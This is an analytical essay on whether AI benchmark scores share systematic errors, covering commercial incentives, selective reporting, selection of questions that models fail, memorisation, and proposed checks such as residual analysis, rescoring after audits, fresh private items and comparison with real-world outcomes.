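AI companies use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors, which gives all of them a reason to raise scores and little reason to look for flaws that inflate them. Eriksson and colleagues cite figures showing that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, so these incentives apply to nearly all of them. Outsiders often lack the information to check the results. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study of 24 well-known language-model benchmarks, of which only four came with scripts for reproducing the results and no more than ten repeated the evaluation or reported statistical significance.

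Incentives can affect rankings because companies don't respond to them equally. Kearns cites research that found selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result gains an advantage over one that tests a single version, even if neither cheats.

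The size of the effect on a broad index is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' comparison of advertised and unadvertised benchmarks was too small to detect a modest effect.

The European review can't settle how common systematic flaws are either, because it deliberately favoured papers about fundamental weaknesses over criticism of individual benchmarks. It covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, found by starting with Raji and colleagues' paper on "general" benchmarks and following references to and from it. It leaves out most papers that introduced new benchmarks. The review is still a good catalogue of possible shared causes.

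### Choosing tests that models fail

Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention if the best models do badly on them. Designers also want room for improvement, so many keep only questions that current models get wrong. This selection makes current models look worse and later progress look faster.

Suppose a benchmark designer has 1,000 candidate questions. The best model always solves 400 of them, never solves another 400, and solves the remaining 200 half the time. The designer tries each question once and keeps the roughly 500 that the model fails, which are the 400 it never solves and about 100 that it failed by chance. If someone runs the same model again, it will pass about 50 of these, so its score will rise from zero to about 10% without any improvement in the model. A rival of equal ability will probably score even higher, because it fails different questions.

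Models do fail these questions, as the benchmark reports. But a reader who takes the questions as typical of the subject will underestimate the original model, which could solve half of the full set. Some of the apparent progress in later scores will also be only a recovery from bad luck.

This selection lowers scores, whereas commercial incentives and a preference for gradable tasks tend to raise them. Shared errors can therefore partly offset each other in a given score, but not in the trend across models if newer models gain both from a recovery of this kind and from more practice with benchmark-like tasks.

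### Fodor's critique and the outside evidence

James Fodor concludes in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) that benchmark performance isn't a reliable indicator of language models' general cognitive capabilities. He thinks the problem is how the field uses benchmarks, so adding more of them wouldn't solve it. Researchers and companies are rewarded for high scores, and adapt models and training methods to achieve them. As a result, scores are no longer a good guide to how a model performs on similar tasks elsewhere. Few benchmark designers check whether their scores predict anything of practical importance.

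Fodor supports this with experiments in which small changes to a test caused large drops in scores. In one, GPT-4 answered 65% of publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. In another, researchers changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and scores fell by 1 to 9 points. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores by up to 65 points, though only by 17 for o1-preview, a reasoning model and the newest in the comparison. Fodor takes such results as evidence that models often learn superficial rules rather than the structure of a problem.

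Since Fodor wrote, the record on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixteenfold, and a model has supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm. Models should have made little progress on work outside benchmarks if scores had risen mainly for the reasons he gives, so these results count strongly against the view that the upward trend is an illusion. They don't show that models have improved as much as the scores imply. Fodor's complaint that benchmark designers rarely compare their scores with practical outcomes still matters, because when METR made that comparison, the scores were much too high.

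Outside evidence of this kind is valuable even in small amounts. If benchmark errors have a correlation of 0.3, 20 benchmarks are as informative as 3.0 independent ones, and 40 are as informative as 3.1. Adding one equally precise measure with unrelated errors to the original 20 raises the figure to 4.0. A client who looks at finished work and an expert who checks a proof can both make mistakes, but their mistakes are unlikely to match the errors in a hidden test suite.

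### Looking for patterns in what is left over

Researchers could test for shared errors by estimating each model's general capability, using it to predict the model's score on every benchmark, and subtracting the predicted scores from the actual ones. These residuals should have no pattern if flaws are idiosyncratic, but should rise and fall together across benchmarks that share a format, a grader or a source if flaws are systematic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* recommends removing the general component in this way as a next step.

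Epoch AI's analysis is some evidence against strong distortions shared by large groups of benchmarks, at least in the collection it studied. After Epoch removed the first component, only one other stood out from noise, a borderline component it named after Claude. If half the benchmarks had shared a large distortion that the other half lacked, another clear component should have appeared.

Residuals can cluster because of real skills, as when a model is unusually good at programming, so the most useful comparison is between benchmarks on the same subject with different formats. The results also depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size.

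Above all, the test can't detect a distortion that affects every benchmark. If a model scores higher on all of them because its developer trained it for tests, the calculation will subtract that advantage as part of the model's capability.

### Rescoring models after an audit

Auditors can measure part of the error directly by correcting a benchmark's faulty items and grading the models again. The change in each model's score is the error the faults caused. If auditors do this for the same models on several benchmarks, they can calculate how strongly the errors correlate, which is the r in the formula.

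Suppose that correcting one benchmark lowers four models' scores by 2, 3, 10 and 2 points. If correcting a second benchmark lowers them by 1, 3, 9 and 3 points, the third model gained most from weak tests on both, and averaging the original scores would preserve its advantage. If the second correction instead lowers them by 9, 2, 3 and 3 points, a different model gained most on each benchmark, and averaging would reduce both models' advantages.

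Rescoring a single benchmark can show whether its errors are shared across models. When Wang and colleagues removed flawed items from SWE-bench Verified, the leading systems' scores rose by similar amounts, so most of that error had lowered scores across these systems rather than changing the gaps between them. But rescoring one benchmark can't show whether the same systems would gain from corrections to other benchmarks. It also doesn't correct for memorised answers, because a model that remembers the solution to a sound item will pass it before and after rescoring.

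### Writing fresh private items

Test questions that developers have never seen can reveal memorisation. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones added later. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain such a sudden drop.

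Most comparisons between original and new items are less clear-cut because the new items may be more difficult. Testing the same models on several benchmarks would help. Suppose researchers write new items for five benchmarks and test ten models on both versions. If one model drops by 8 points more than the others on all five, something raised its original scores that didn't raise the other models' scores. If different models have unusual drops on different benchmarks, the errors are idiosyncratic and averaging across benchmarks will reduce them.

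Private items of the same type can't detect benchmark-targeted training, though, because a model trained on thousands of competition problems will also do well on new ones. And if all ten models gained equally from leaks, the researchers couldn't tell whether scores dropped on the private items because of the leaks or because those items were harder.

### Predicting real outcomes

If all benchmarks and all models share an error, researchers can measure it only by comparing scores with something outside benchmarks. They could choose a set of real outcomes, such as whether maintainers merge a patch or clients accept a design, and use benchmark scores to predict how often each model will succeed. Choosing the outcomes before seeing the results would prevent them from picking only successes or only failures.

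If most benchmark errors are idiosyncratic, an average of many benchmarks should predict these outcomes better than almost any single benchmark, and its prediction errors should have no pattern. If all models fall short of the prediction by a similar amount, the scores are too high but still useful for ranking. If one developer's models keep falling short while another's don't, the benchmarks favour that developer, and the ranking is wrong as well.

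Such a study would need many more models than METR's review of software patches. With five models, METR could estimate the average gap between tests and maintainers' decisions, but only one, GPT-5, came from outside Anthropic. The poorer quality of its code might reflect a difference between developers or just a difference between those particular models.
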